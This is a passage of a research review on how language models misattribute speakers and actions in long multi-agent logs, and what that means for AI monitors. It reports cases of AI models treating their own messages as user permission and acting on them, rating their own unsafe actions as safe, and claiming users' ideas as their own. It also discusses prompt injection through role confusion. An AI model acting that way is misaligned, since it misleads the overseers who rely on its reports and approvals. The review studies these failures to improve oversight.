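In *SPEAKERMEM-R1*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-luna, the same questions. They also built a memory system, SpeakerMem-R1, that indexes its contents by speaker. The table shows accuracy on the 80 attribution questions, with the GPT-4o-mini figures taken from Owolabi. Because the two studies used different marking and search tools, comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons across a row.

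| What the model answered from | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole chat | 75% | 73.8% | 82.5% |
| Original messages, found by similarity of meaning | 82% | 62.5% | 66.2% |
| Mem0 | 31% | 11.3% | 17.5% |
| A-MEM, another memory system | – | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Subject-Mem | 78% | – | – |
| SpeakerMem-R1 | – | 80.0% | 83.8% |

With the whole chat, GPT-5.6-luna got 14 of the 80 questions wrong. With so few questions, its true accuracy could be about eight percentage points higher or lower, so the table is weak evidence that newer models are better at attribution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better when Owolabi used it to check whether the questions were answerable, averaging at least 0.93 on every type. But it had also written the chats, and Owolabi used its scores to decide which material to keep. The upper limit on misattribution in this test therefore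 ranges from about 7% to about 26%, depending on the model, and the lowest figure is probably too low.

SpeakerMem-R1 keeps every message word for word with its speaker's name. It also keeps derived records that each list a source, the person who supplied the information, and an owner, the person it concerns. For "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", the source is Alice and the owner is Bob. A monitor needs the same distinction when the Planner reports that the Coder has finished a task, because the log contains the Planner's statement but may not contain any action by the Coder.

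DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 73.8% with the whole chat, 80% with SpeakerMem-R1, and 90% with SpeakerMem-R1 when the researchers turned off an optional second search. GPT-5.6-luna answered one more question correctly with SpeakerMem-R1 than with the whole chat. Indexing by speaker thus recovers much of the accuracy that other memory systems lose, but it may add little for a strong model that can already read the whole chat.

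On all SocialMemBench questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 69.2% with the best version of SpeakerMem-R1. It scored 42.6% without the original messages and 54.8% without the derived records. If an operator has to shorten a log for a monitor, this is a reason to keep the original lines, with the speakers' names, beside any summary.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, to write the derived records. They compared each record i that it wrote with each reference record j using the score

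match(i, j) = [same owner] × [same source] × [same type of record] × s(i, j).

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and s measures how similar the wording is, with values below 0.5 counted as 0. A record with the right content under the wrong person's name scores 0. The researchers then combined the owners' results, weighting the average 0.8 and the worst 0.2, so that bad records about a quiet member would still lower the score when the records about a talkative member were good.

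The same scoring would suit a monitor's report on several agents if the report were also scored a second time without the owner and source conditions. Misattributed and invented records both earn nothing in the first score, so it mixes the two errors. Only the misattributed records would gain marks in the second, because their content is real.

#### Workplace conversations and real chats

*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on about 120,000 invented workplace messages from four industries. Each question comes from a particular member of the group, and the right answer can depend on who is asking. For example, "token" means a piece of text to a language engineer but a login credential to a system designer. Other questions use "I", so a system must identify whose history to search.

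The best system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. BM25, a standard method of keyword search, reached 43.2% and beat four of the five agent memory systems. No system exceeded 27.1% on questions about changed decisions or 37.7% on questions about ambiguous terms. Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a baseline system had failed to answer, so these figures don't estimate how often such systems fail in ordinary use.

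They sorted the failures by cause. The systems failed to find the relevant message for 41% to 79% of the questions that had an answer. For another 7% to 24%, they found the message but the model still answered wrongly. Neither figure shows whose information the wrong answer contained. A wrong deadline might be an old one, a date that another member proposed, or one the model made up. None of the systems compared had the whole conversation in its input, so the results are weak evidence about a monitor that reads the full log.

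SpeakerMem-R1 scored 47.9% on this benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 44.6% for keyword search. With GPT-5.6-luna, keyword search scored higher, at 46.2% compared with 42.7% for SpeakerMem-R1.

A model can have the full text and still use it poorly. Owolabi cites a result from EverMemBench, another benchmark of workplace conversations. On questions that required combining several pieces of evidence, Gemini 3 Flash answered 26.5% correctly when given the whole conversation and 88.4% when given only the relevant passages. Much of the difficulty was evidently in finding those passages.

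*One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-terra, on 50 real Chinese group chats with 80,299 messages. On questions about a chat's history, a model with the full text scored 0.570, and the best memory system, using the same model, scored 0.621. On requests for help, such as drafting a reminder for the group, the scores were 0.431 and 0.247 respectively.

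With the full text, the score on such requests fell from 0.505 when the reply depended on one fact to 0.303 when the chat contained conflicting values, as when a group moved its departure from 1 May to 30 April. Recent models therefore still have trouble with group conversations, but the trouble may not be misattribution. The scores count recovered facts and points on a marking scheme, so a model can lose marks for omitting a fact, using an old date or attributing one traveller's wish to another.

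### Questions that join two people

A question can contain a misattribution to test whether the model accepts it. In LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between two people, 446 of the 1,986 questions may do this. Zheng and colleagues describe them as "adversarial or misleading", and SpeakerMem-R1 answered 83% of them correctly. It is unclear from this description whether the questions attribute one speaker's actions or words to the other. Asking when Ann adopted the dog that Bob adopted would test misattribution, while asking about a dog that neither of them has would test fabrication. Someone would have to sort the questions by type before the score could be used as a misattribution rate.

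*M3-SLU* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether models can track who said or did what. It uses recordings of meetings, dinner parties, scenes from *Friends* and two-person dialogues, cut into segments that mostly last one to three minutes. In 4,926 items, the model answers a question with a short phrase. In another 7,947, it judges whether the same person said or did two things.

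For the payroll log, such an item would require the model to judge whether the agent that opened the payroll file also emailed the vendor. Both actions happened, but different agents took them. The statement that one agent did both is a *conjunction foil*, a false test statement whose parts are each true of some entity, but not of the same one. A model can't reject it just by checking that both actions are in the log.

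Kwon and colleagues compared clean text, in which every line had the correct speaker label, with automatic transcripts and with the audio itself.

| Input | Model | Short answers | Same person or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8% | 57.9% |
| Automatic transcript | Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 56.2% |
| Clean text | Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 54.1% |
| Automatic transcript | Mistral 7B | 76.7% | 54.9% |
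| Automatic transcript | Mistral 24B | 80.7% | 65.4% |
| Audio | Voxtral 24B | 83.8% | 51.7% |
| Audio | Qwen3-Omni 30B | 77.6% | 57.6% |

The automatic transcripts in the table come from one combination of open tools, DiariZen and Whisper. Clean text raised Llama's score on the short answers by 17 points but its score on the same-person questions by less than two, so poor transcription can't explain its low score on the second task. Kwon and colleagues note that a model can answer some of the short questions from context without identifying the speaker. Similarly, a monitor could answer "What did the Reviewer send?" without identifying the sender if the log contained only one email.

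Even here, accuracy doesn't give a misattribution rate, because it combines two kinds of error that Kwon and colleagues do not report separately. If half the items are true, a model that always answers "true" and one that always answers "false" both score 50%, but the first wrongly merges two people on every false item, while the second never merges anyone and instead splits one person into two on every true item. The misattribution rate is the share of false items that the model accepts. To allow for a general tendency to answer "true", researchers would compare this rate with the share of true items that the model accepts, as the d′ measure in Gong's experiments does.

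The scores are dated, and more capable models may find these questions much easier when every line has the correct name. Kwon and colleagues tested only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on clean transcripts, and Mistral 24B did better on the same-person questions with a faulty transcript than either smaller model did with a clean one.

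## Role labels, quoted claims and a model's own work

Small models did badly on Kwon and colleagues' same-person questions even when every line had the correct speaker's name. A correct *role label*, the tag or name that marks who produced a passage, doesn't guarantee that a model will identify the source correctly. The model may get it wrong when the passage sounds like someone else, repeats someone else's claim, or is the model's own work.

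### Style against label

A chat model receives its whole input as one stream of text. Tags in the stream mark each stretch as the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, a tool's output, the model's private reasoning or its reply (the "assistant" role). *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether a model's activations depend on these tags or on the style of the text inside them.

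They used probes, as Gong did, but had to avoid a trap in training them. In ordinary conversations, tags and style go together, because user tags mostly contain questions and assistant tags mostly contain answers. A probe trained on such conversations might learn to detect either one. For each model, Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each, one for every role, with identical words inside different tags. Only the effect of the tags could tell the copies apart. For a token with activation h, the trained probe then estimates

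P(role | h),

the probability of each role given that activation.

The first experiment applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The table shows how strongly each kind of text registered as its original role.

| Tags | Reasoning | Assistant's replies | User's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% | 96% | 74% |
| No tags | 82% | 92% | 75% |
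| User tags around everything | 85% | 92% | 82% |

Removing the tags made little difference, even though the probes had learned only from the tags. With user tags around the whole conversation, the probes scored the reasoning as only 2% user and the replies as 1%.

Ye and colleagues then repeated the test on four open models with 200 conversations, this time putting everything inside tool tags. The user messages came from real people, and each model wrote its own replies so that it would be reading text in its own style.

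| Model | Assistant text in assistant tags | Assistant text in tool tags | User text in user tags | User text in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.8% | 85.1% | 99.7% | 87.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 93.4% | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 99.8% | 97.6% | 88.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 92.7% | 90.4% | 83.6% | 75.7% |

In the tool-tag columns, assistant-style text still scored 85% to 98% assistant. These scores would be close to zero if the activations followed the tags. The tags lowered the scores by only 2 to 12 percentage points.

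Cues as small as a missing space can matter. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning starts immediately after a tag, so its first word has no space before it. The word "The" strongly raised the reasoning score when it had no leading space, but not when it had one. Text also registered less as the developer's instructions the further it was from the start of the input, and inserting the correct tags didn't change this.

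These results show that tags and style move the activations in the same direction and that style moves them further, but not that a model has lost track of the tag. Other parts of the activations that this probe doesn't measure might still hold that information, and the model can also attend to the tag itself. Ye and colleagues found that the scores predicted how models behaved in separate security tests, so the models appear to use this signal. But the researchers did not ask a model to name the source of a passage, which is what a monitor has to do, and they probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Models do follow some labels closely. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that agents formed groups by their visible model-family labels even when those labels were shuffled.

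A monitor usually receives a transcript as plain text inside a single message, with names in place of tags. The probes distinguish a user from a tool, but not a Coder from a Reviewer. Both agents write like assistants, and if they run on the same model, as in AG2's sample session, their styles may be almost identical. The monitor then has to rely on the names to tell them apart.

Style is more likely to mislead a monitor when one agent's words appear under a tool's label. In multi-agent work, a subagent often returns its findings to the main agent as a tool result. The findings read like an assistant's reply, so a monitor might credit them to the main agent. Nobody has tested this prediction, but researchers could easily do so by giving a monitor the same findings in fluent prose and as a terse list of fields, then comparing how often it attributes each version to the main agent.

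#### Claude Code and the user's voice

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have reported a similar confusion. In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes Claude sending messages to itself and then treating them as the user's. In one case, Claude told itself that Dwyer's typos were intentional, deployed the work anyway and insisted that Dwyer had said so. In another, posted on Reddit, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" and attributed the instruction to the user. In a third, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval. Dwyer had already reported two cases in January, in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (2026).

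If Claude had the right labels, these are unusually harmful misattributions. The instruction is in the record, but Claude attributes it to the only party who can give permission.

Dwyer instead suspected that the software around the model, often called the *harness*, was labelling Claude's internal messages as the user's. If so, the labels were wrong and Claude read them correctly. In an update, Dwyer notes that several readers doubted this explanation because people had seen similar behaviour in other interfaces and with other models, including on ChatGPT's website. The problem also seemed to occur as conversations approached the limit of what the model can take in. That timing would fit a model that makes mistakes when it has to handle too much text, but it would also fit a labelling fault, because software often shortens or summarises a conversation at that point.

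The exact input to the model would show whether the harness was at fault, with Claude's message inside a user tag, or the model was, with the message inside an assistant tag. Dwyer's screenshots show only the conversation as users saw it, so either explanation is possible. The reports also aren't enough to estimate how often this happens. Dwyer saw it a few times in one day and then not for months, and suspects that people notice it only when Claude gives itself permission to do something bad.

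A wrong name counts as a monitor's error only if the log contained the right one. Researchers measuring misattribution therefore need to check the labels in their logs, or they may count the harness's mistakes as the monitor's.

### Reporting a claim and making it

A correctly labelled passage can also report someone else's claim or action. SpeakerMem-R1's separate fields for source and owner are meant to handle this case. A model that scores agents can get every name right and still mishandle such a report if it isn't told to identify whose claim it is.

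*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) documents such a case. Three agents, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor, prepared a trip for two people. The trip's destination, arrival airport, dates, budget, weather and length each had a correct value. Rodrigues gave the booking agent the wrong destination and airport, the advisor weather for the wrong month, and the planner an incomplete itinerary. The agents exchanged no messages in one condition, while in the other each agent's output went to both teammates.

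A judge, GPT-4o-mini, then listed every fact that each output contradicted. The error rate, which was the share of the six facts on that list, rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with them. In an earlier version of the work, Rodrigues had interpreted a similar rise as contamination, where one agent's error spreads to its teammates.

An agent that reads its teammates' messages can discuss their errors. Rodrigues gives the example of a planner that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". The planner has noticed a conflict and has not accepted Lisbon, but a judge told to list any incompatible statement will still count the sentence as an error about the destination.

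To separate the two, Rodrigues had three newer judges from different companies label each fact in the saved outputs. An output could assert a wrong value as its own, attribute a wrong value to another source, assert only correct values, or not address the fact. Each label needed the votes of at least two judges. A wrong value that appears in an output falls under one of the first two labels, so

mentioned = asserted + attributed.

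The same equation holds for the change between conditions. If agents attribute a larger share of the wrong values to others, they also mention a larger share, even if no agent asserts anything new.

| Score | No messages | Messages shared | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| New judges, mentioned | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| New judges, asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |
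| New judges, attributed | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |

The new judges reproduced most of the original rise when Rodrigues counted mentions. The effect on assertions was −0.0208 (95% interval −0.0458 to +0.0041). This interval includes zero, so there is no clear change, but it rules out an increase near 0.265.

A short calculation shows how reports alone could produce such a large rise. The booking agent wrote three of the eight outputs that the judge scored in each trial, and its teammates wrote the other five. If every teammate output mentioned both the wrong destination and the wrong airport, which are two of the six facts, the overall rate would rise by

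(5/8) × (2/6) = 0.208.

The teammates' reports of these two facts added 0.204 to the score, so sharing messages raised the score on those facts almost to its maximum. But according to the judges' majority labels, none of the 50 teammate outputs asserted the wrong destination. Of the 50, 49 attributed it to another source and one gave the correct destination.

The confusion also occurred when the agents exchanged no messages. In that condition, the original judge marked the planner wrong about the trip's length in every output. According to the new labels, the planner asserted a wrong length in only 5% of these outputs, and in 92% it pointed out that its itinerary did not match the length it had been given.

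#### The wrong question

The original judge was asked whether an output contained a statement that contradicted a fact. A report of a teammate's error does contain one, so the judge did not fail at binding. The mistake was to treat its answer as a measure of what the agent believed. The new judges agreed well with the original one when Rodrigues counted their labels as mentions, so a more capable judge with the same instructions would probably have produced the same misleading result. The remedy is to ask the judge whether the agent asserts the value or reports that someone else did.

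A monitor's operator can make the same mistake. Suppose the Planner writes in the payroll log that the Reviewer has emailed an outside address. A monitor instructed to flag every agent whose messages mention outside contact will flag the Planner. If the operator reads that flag as "the Planner contacted an outsider", the monitor will appear to have misattributed the email, even though it followed its instructions correctly.

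Rodrigues reports that three of the 50 teammate outputs named the wrong agent as the source of the wrong city. Under the new labels, these count as ordinary reports because the agents still attributed the city to someone else. A three-way log of who claimed what was therefore enough to produce some wrong names, though the agents were planning a trip, not monitoring. To measure misattribution in this setting, a judge would need another label for reports that name the wrong source.

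#### How far the result extends

These results come from one test setup with 13 handwritten scenarios. The three judges agree well, but they could be making the same mistakes. No human has labelled the outputs yet, though Rodrigues has set aside 120 for this. In the main comparison, only ten trials had shared messages, and the prompts told agents to flag conflicts, which encourages the reports that misled the original judge. In a second task, planning a software project, sharing messages had no clear effect on mentions or assertions.

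Rodrigues also checked whether the score could detect assertions at all. The score rose by 0.12 when the agents received wrong information, but 97% of that rise came from the booking agent, whose instructions told it to state the wrong values. The check therefore doesn't show whether the judges would notice a teammate quietly adopting a wrong value.

New trials in November 2026 gave mixed results. With 40 trials per condition and two Claude judges, the effect on assertions was −0.0505 when both judges had to agree and +0.0161 when one was enough. The second figure's interval is above zero, so some spread of errors remains possible. Mentions rose under both rules, and still rose after Rodrigues removed the instructions to report conflicts.

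The gap between the measures was wider when a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, played the agents. In 16 trials per condition, with the same model as judge, the rate of asserted errors fell from 0.156 to 0.018 when agents shared messages, while mentions rose from 0.345 to 0.573. A judge that counts mentions would have rated message sharing as worse, even though agents asserted far fewer errors in that condition.

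### When the model did the work itself

In many systems, an agent reviews its own work, often in the same conversation where it did it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge an action differently when the conversation presents it as their own. The ten models they tested included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced.

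In the main coding experiment, a model wrote a patch for a real software problem, and the project's own tests showed whether it worked. The model then rated the patch's correctness in one of three arrangements:

- Fresh conversation: the patch appears in a user's message.
- Previous turn: the patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Same turn: the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

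The researchers used *AUROC* to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. It was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, but when the patch appeared as the model's own work, it fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn arrangement and 0.89 in the same turn. It fell because the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones.

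The effect also appeared in safety judgments. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation presented it as their own. In a simulated office where an agent could leak confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation but 0 when the same leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Allowing a model to reason longer did not consistently reduce the effect.

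Telling a model that it had written the patch hardly changed its rating. In a fresh conversation, ratings usually stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, another model or nobody. Models were more lenient when the patch was in their own turn, especially if they had written it. Putting another model's patch there often had little or no effect.

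This limits what we can infer from Ye and colleagues' probes. GPT-5 rated its own patches with almost perfect accuracy when they appeared in a user's message. If style alone decided whose work a model thought it was reading, we would expect it to be lenient there too. The bias seems to require that the model's own work appear in the model's own turn. The comparison is loose, however, because code may reveal its author less clearly than prose does, and a model could recognise its work without being lenient.

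A model with self-attribution bias can correctly identify who acted and still judge its own actions too kindly, which makes this different from misattribution. In a multi-agent log, the bias could still change who gets the blame. If the Coder reviews a shared log in the same conversation where it did its work, it may excuse its own actions while judging the Reviewer's as strictly as usual. Khullar and colleagues did not test this, and their experiments used short, simple tasks instead of long transcripts. An operator can avoid most of the risk by giving the log to the monitor in a new conversation. A test of a self-reviewing agent should also use actions the agent has just taken, because prepared examples can hide the bias.

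#### Taking over a user's idea

Agents can also claim work that isn't theirs. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would follow plausible but wrong suggestions added to the users' instructions in existing benchmarks. For some coding tasks, they also examined how agents described these suggestions afterwards.

In one task, the user proposed changing a method called "stack". The agent, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, later described its "gut feeling" that the problem lay in that method. In another task, the user blamed a form that failed to clean up usernames, and the same model wrote that it had "initially" thought of this itself.

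To measure how common this was, Wu and colleagues had a language model extract every claim that an agent framed either as its own ("I think") or as someone else's ("the user suggested"). The model then checked which claims concerned the user's wrong suggestion. Agents might reach the same idea independently, so the researchers ran the same check on tasks where the user had made no suggestion. In both models they examined, agents presented the idea as their own more than twice as often when the user had suggested it.

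Given this comparison, coincidence is unlikely to explain the whole increase, but some of these claims may still be true. An agent that agrees with a suggestion after considering it can truthfully write "I think the fault is in this method", but "My initial thought" is harder to defend when the idea came from the user. The count also depends on a language model's judgment of who originated an idea, which is similar to the task whose reliability is in question.

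An agent's own account is therefore unreliable evidence of where an idea came from. Suppose the user suggests sending the payroll file to an outside accountant, and the Coder later writes "My plan is to send the file to the accountant". A monitor that relies on the Coder's sentence will credit the idea to the Coder instead of the user, even though it has quoted the log accurately and named the right speaker. To find the source, the monitor has to search back through the log for the first line in which anyone proposed sending the file.

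## Finding the responsible agent in a long transcript

Developers face a similar search for the agent to fix when a multi-agent task fails. *Failure attribution* is the task of naming the agent, and often the step, that caused the failure. Since 2025, researchers have tested language models on this task with full multi-agent logs, which makes it close to a monitor's task. But when a judge, the model that reads the log, names the wrong agent, it may have misjudged which action caused the failure rather than confused who did what.

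### The earliest decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the cause of a failure as the mistake whose correction would have prevented it. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Correct that one action, keep every earlier step, and let the later steps follow from the correction. If the run then succeeds, the mistake was *decisive*. With Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one,

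Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at t) = 0,

and Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise. A run can contain several decisive mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest:

(i*, t*) = the pair with the smallest t for which Δ(i, t) = 1.

Suppose again that the company in the payroll log wanted the November total. The run would have succeeded if the Planner had assigned November on line 1, or if the Coder had opened the November file on line 2. Line 1 comes first, so the Planner is responsible. Only one agent acts at each step, so a judge that finds the right step can read the agent's name there.

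Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. In each run, a team of agents tried to answer a real-world question, for example by browsing the web or reading files. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

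The researchers compared three ways for a judge to read a log:

- Whole log: the judge reads everything and then names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the judge reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the judge says which half of the log contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over both kinds of log and over runs with and without the correct answer to the team's question.

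| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step at fault, and these results came from different methods. A judge that reads the log one step at a time has to decide before it has seen what the other agents did. Reading the whole log at once lets the judge compare agents, but this method did worse than chance at finding the step.

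On the Magentic-One logs, Zhang and colleagues combined the methods by having the judge name the responsible agent from the whole log and then search only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3% but used about nine times as many tokens as reading the whole log once. If the judge names the wrong agent at the start, the search can't find the right step.

Accuracy also fell as logs grew, and step accuracy was close to zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps. This agrees with the effects of load in controlled tasks, but a longer log also has more steps to choose from.

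### Results from 2026

In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained judges to identify the responsible agent more accurately. A judge first proposes an agent and a step. Three evaluators, copies of the same model with different instructions, then reread the log and each give an answer and a confidence level. The researchers combined these answers in a weighted vote and fine-tuned the judge on the results. On the short Who&When logs, Qwen2.5 7B named the right agent 69% of the time, compared with 31% when it simply read the whole log. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/42, so the test set probably had only 42 logs. In that case, the true accuracy could be about 14 percentage points higher or lower.

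In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) structured the models' reasoning without training them further. The judge lists suspicious steps, maps which steps depended on which, and picks a likely culprit. A second model then estimates how far correcting nearby steps would move the final result towards the right answer, which the researchers supply. They report accuracy only for identifying the step at fault, not the agent. DeepSeek-R1 reached 53% on the short logs, compared with 27% when it read them step by step. On the Magentic-One logs, GPT-5 did best with 24%.

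Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026) collected 220 new failures for a benchmark called TraceElephant. The logs record what each agent received as well as what it produced. The judge can look up parts of the log as it works, and in one version it can rerun the system from a suspected step to see whether a change helps.

| Method | Logs | Model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
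| Xia and colleagues | Who&When, short | Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 69.1% | 38.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Who&When, short | DeepSeek-R1 671B | – | 53.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Who&When, Magentic-One | GPT-5 | – | 24.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, without reruns | TraceElephant | – | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | TraceElephant | – | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o were among the stronger models that Chen and colleagues compared. The rows are not a ranking, because the logs differ between them and only Xia and colleagues withheld the correct answer from the judge. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so current judges may do better. Still, methods designed for this task named the wrong agent in about a third of failures.

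### Right about the actions, wrong about the cause

That third is not a misattribution rate. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which agents had to find the missing character in a program written in the obscure language Unlambda. The WebSurfer returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the Orchestrator passed them on without checking them at step 9, and the Assistant made up a solution from them at step 12. The benchmark lists the Assistant as the responsible agent. A judge could describe all three actions correctly, credit each to the right agent, and still be marked wrong for blaming the WebSurfer.

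Xia and colleagues found that judges often wrongly blamed the same agents, such as the Verification Expert in the short logs and the WebSurfer in Magentic-One. These agents tend to work late in a run, where earlier mistakes first become visible, and the researchers think judges blame the agent whose step reveals a mistake instead of the agent that made it. These agents are also among those most often at fault, so a judge that had learned only that pattern would make similar mistakes. Neither explanation involves confusion about who acted. A judge may also blame an agent for quoting a teammate's error, as Rodrigues's judge did.

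A judge can also name the right agent after misattributing an action. In the November example, it might wrongly attribute opening the October file to the Planner, name the Planner for that reason, and still be scored as correct. A judge can therefore misattribute actions more often than it names the wrong agent.

The right answer also depends on the definition of responsibility. If a later agent has the job of catching earlier mistakes and misses one, Chen and colleagues blame that agent rather than the one that made the mistake, because until then the system could have recovered. Suppose the Reviewer's job in the payroll log had included checking the month. The Planner would be responsible under Zhang and colleagues' definition, and the Reviewer under Chen and colleagues'. A judge that correctly identified what every agent did would still be wrong under one of the two definitions.

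#### Experts disagree too

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to a failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. The experts disagreed partly because they had different plans in mind. Someone who expects the agents to search the web first will fault a step that someone else considers a reasonable attempt to write code.

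These figures concern steps, and two experts who mark different steps may still blame the same agent. In TraceElephant, each expert had to choose one agent and one step. Before discussion, their agreement was higher for agents (0.72) than for steps (0.64), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The multi-perspective benchmark ranks steps by how many experts marked them, instead of using a single right answer. The researchers ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how many runs marked them, and compared the two rankings on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest model overall. It scored 0.44 on the hand-built system's logs, where random rankings scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the shorter, automatically generated logs, where random rankings scored 0.31.

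The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks underestimated models. The results show that some answers those benchmarks marked wrong were defensible, but a score of 0.44 could still include many real mistakes on longer logs. The scores measure agreement about steps, so they can't show how often a model confused two agents.

Judges that read the whole log name both an agent and a step, so these benchmarks could come closer to measuring misattribution by checking in the log whether that agent acted at that step. If a judge answers "the Coder, at line 5" and the Reviewer wrote line 5, the answer contradicts the log, whatever caused the failure. The judge may have confused the agents or miscounted the lines, and its written explanation would often show which. Separate scores for the agent and the step can't reveal these contradictions, but anyone with the saved answers could count them.

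### Guessing the label from surface cues

A judge can also name the right step without comparing it with the rest of the log. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (October 2026), Xu and Gao tested three newer benchmarks for clues that give away the label. In Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, the benchmark's developers insert an error at one step of a run, and the judge must find it. AFTraj mixes inserted errors with mistakes that agents made on their own. In Aegis, the judge must name every faulty agent in a conversation.

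In some agent logs, many errors that should be impossible to recognise from a single step can be found without comparing steps. In one Who&When Pro log, an agent in a text game declares a book ready to be placed before it has found one. To see that this is wrong, a judge has to compare the claim with an earlier step, which notes that the book isn't there. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting classifier that can't make this comparison, because it scores each step separately and picks the most suspicious one. It found the error in all 311 logs from this agent, ALFAgent, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8% after reading the whole log. On 3,276 logs from another agent system, smolagents, the classifier found 95.2% of the errors from the agent's written reasoning alone.

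The classifier relied heavily on common words such as "already", "so" and "now". The inserted errors may carry traces of how the developers produced them, or they may be so obvious that a careful reader can spot them without reading any other step. Xu and Gao could not distinguish between these explanations.

ALFAgent's logs also contain a cue unrelated to the mistake. After the developers insert an error, the run continues without any written reasoning, so a rule that picks the last step with reasoning is right in 310 of the 311 logs, even though it ignores the content of the steps.

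To find out whether judges use this cue, Xu and Gao filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible text about the task. This extended the reasoning to the end of the log without moving the error. They tested ordinary judges and two small models they had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels, with two training runs per model.

| Judge | Accuracy on original logs | Points lost after the change |
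|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, fine-tuned | 99.7–100% | 97.7 and 99.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 99.7–100% | 35.7 and 30.9 |
| Classifier that reads one step at a time | 100% | 9.0 |

The fine-tuned models beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points on the original logs, but much of their skill depended on where the reasoning stopped. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B lost only 4.5 points when the text was added, so the added text can't have been the main problem. In all their new errors after the change, the fine-tuned models named steps that came after the real mistake, mostly towards the end of the log. A judge with this bias would tend to blame whichever agents act last in a multi-agent log.

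Ordinary judges look better in AFTraj. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn at a time each found 82 of 163 errors, but only 36 were found by both. The classifier found more of the inserted errors (65.7% against 48.1%), while GPT-4.1 found more of the mistakes that agents made unprompted (54.5% against 20.0%). Part of this difference may come from the subject of the tasks, because every coding failure in the test was inserted. But a judge that relied only on the surface cues would be unlikely to do as well as GPT-4.1 did on the unprompted mistakes.

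#### Blaming everyone

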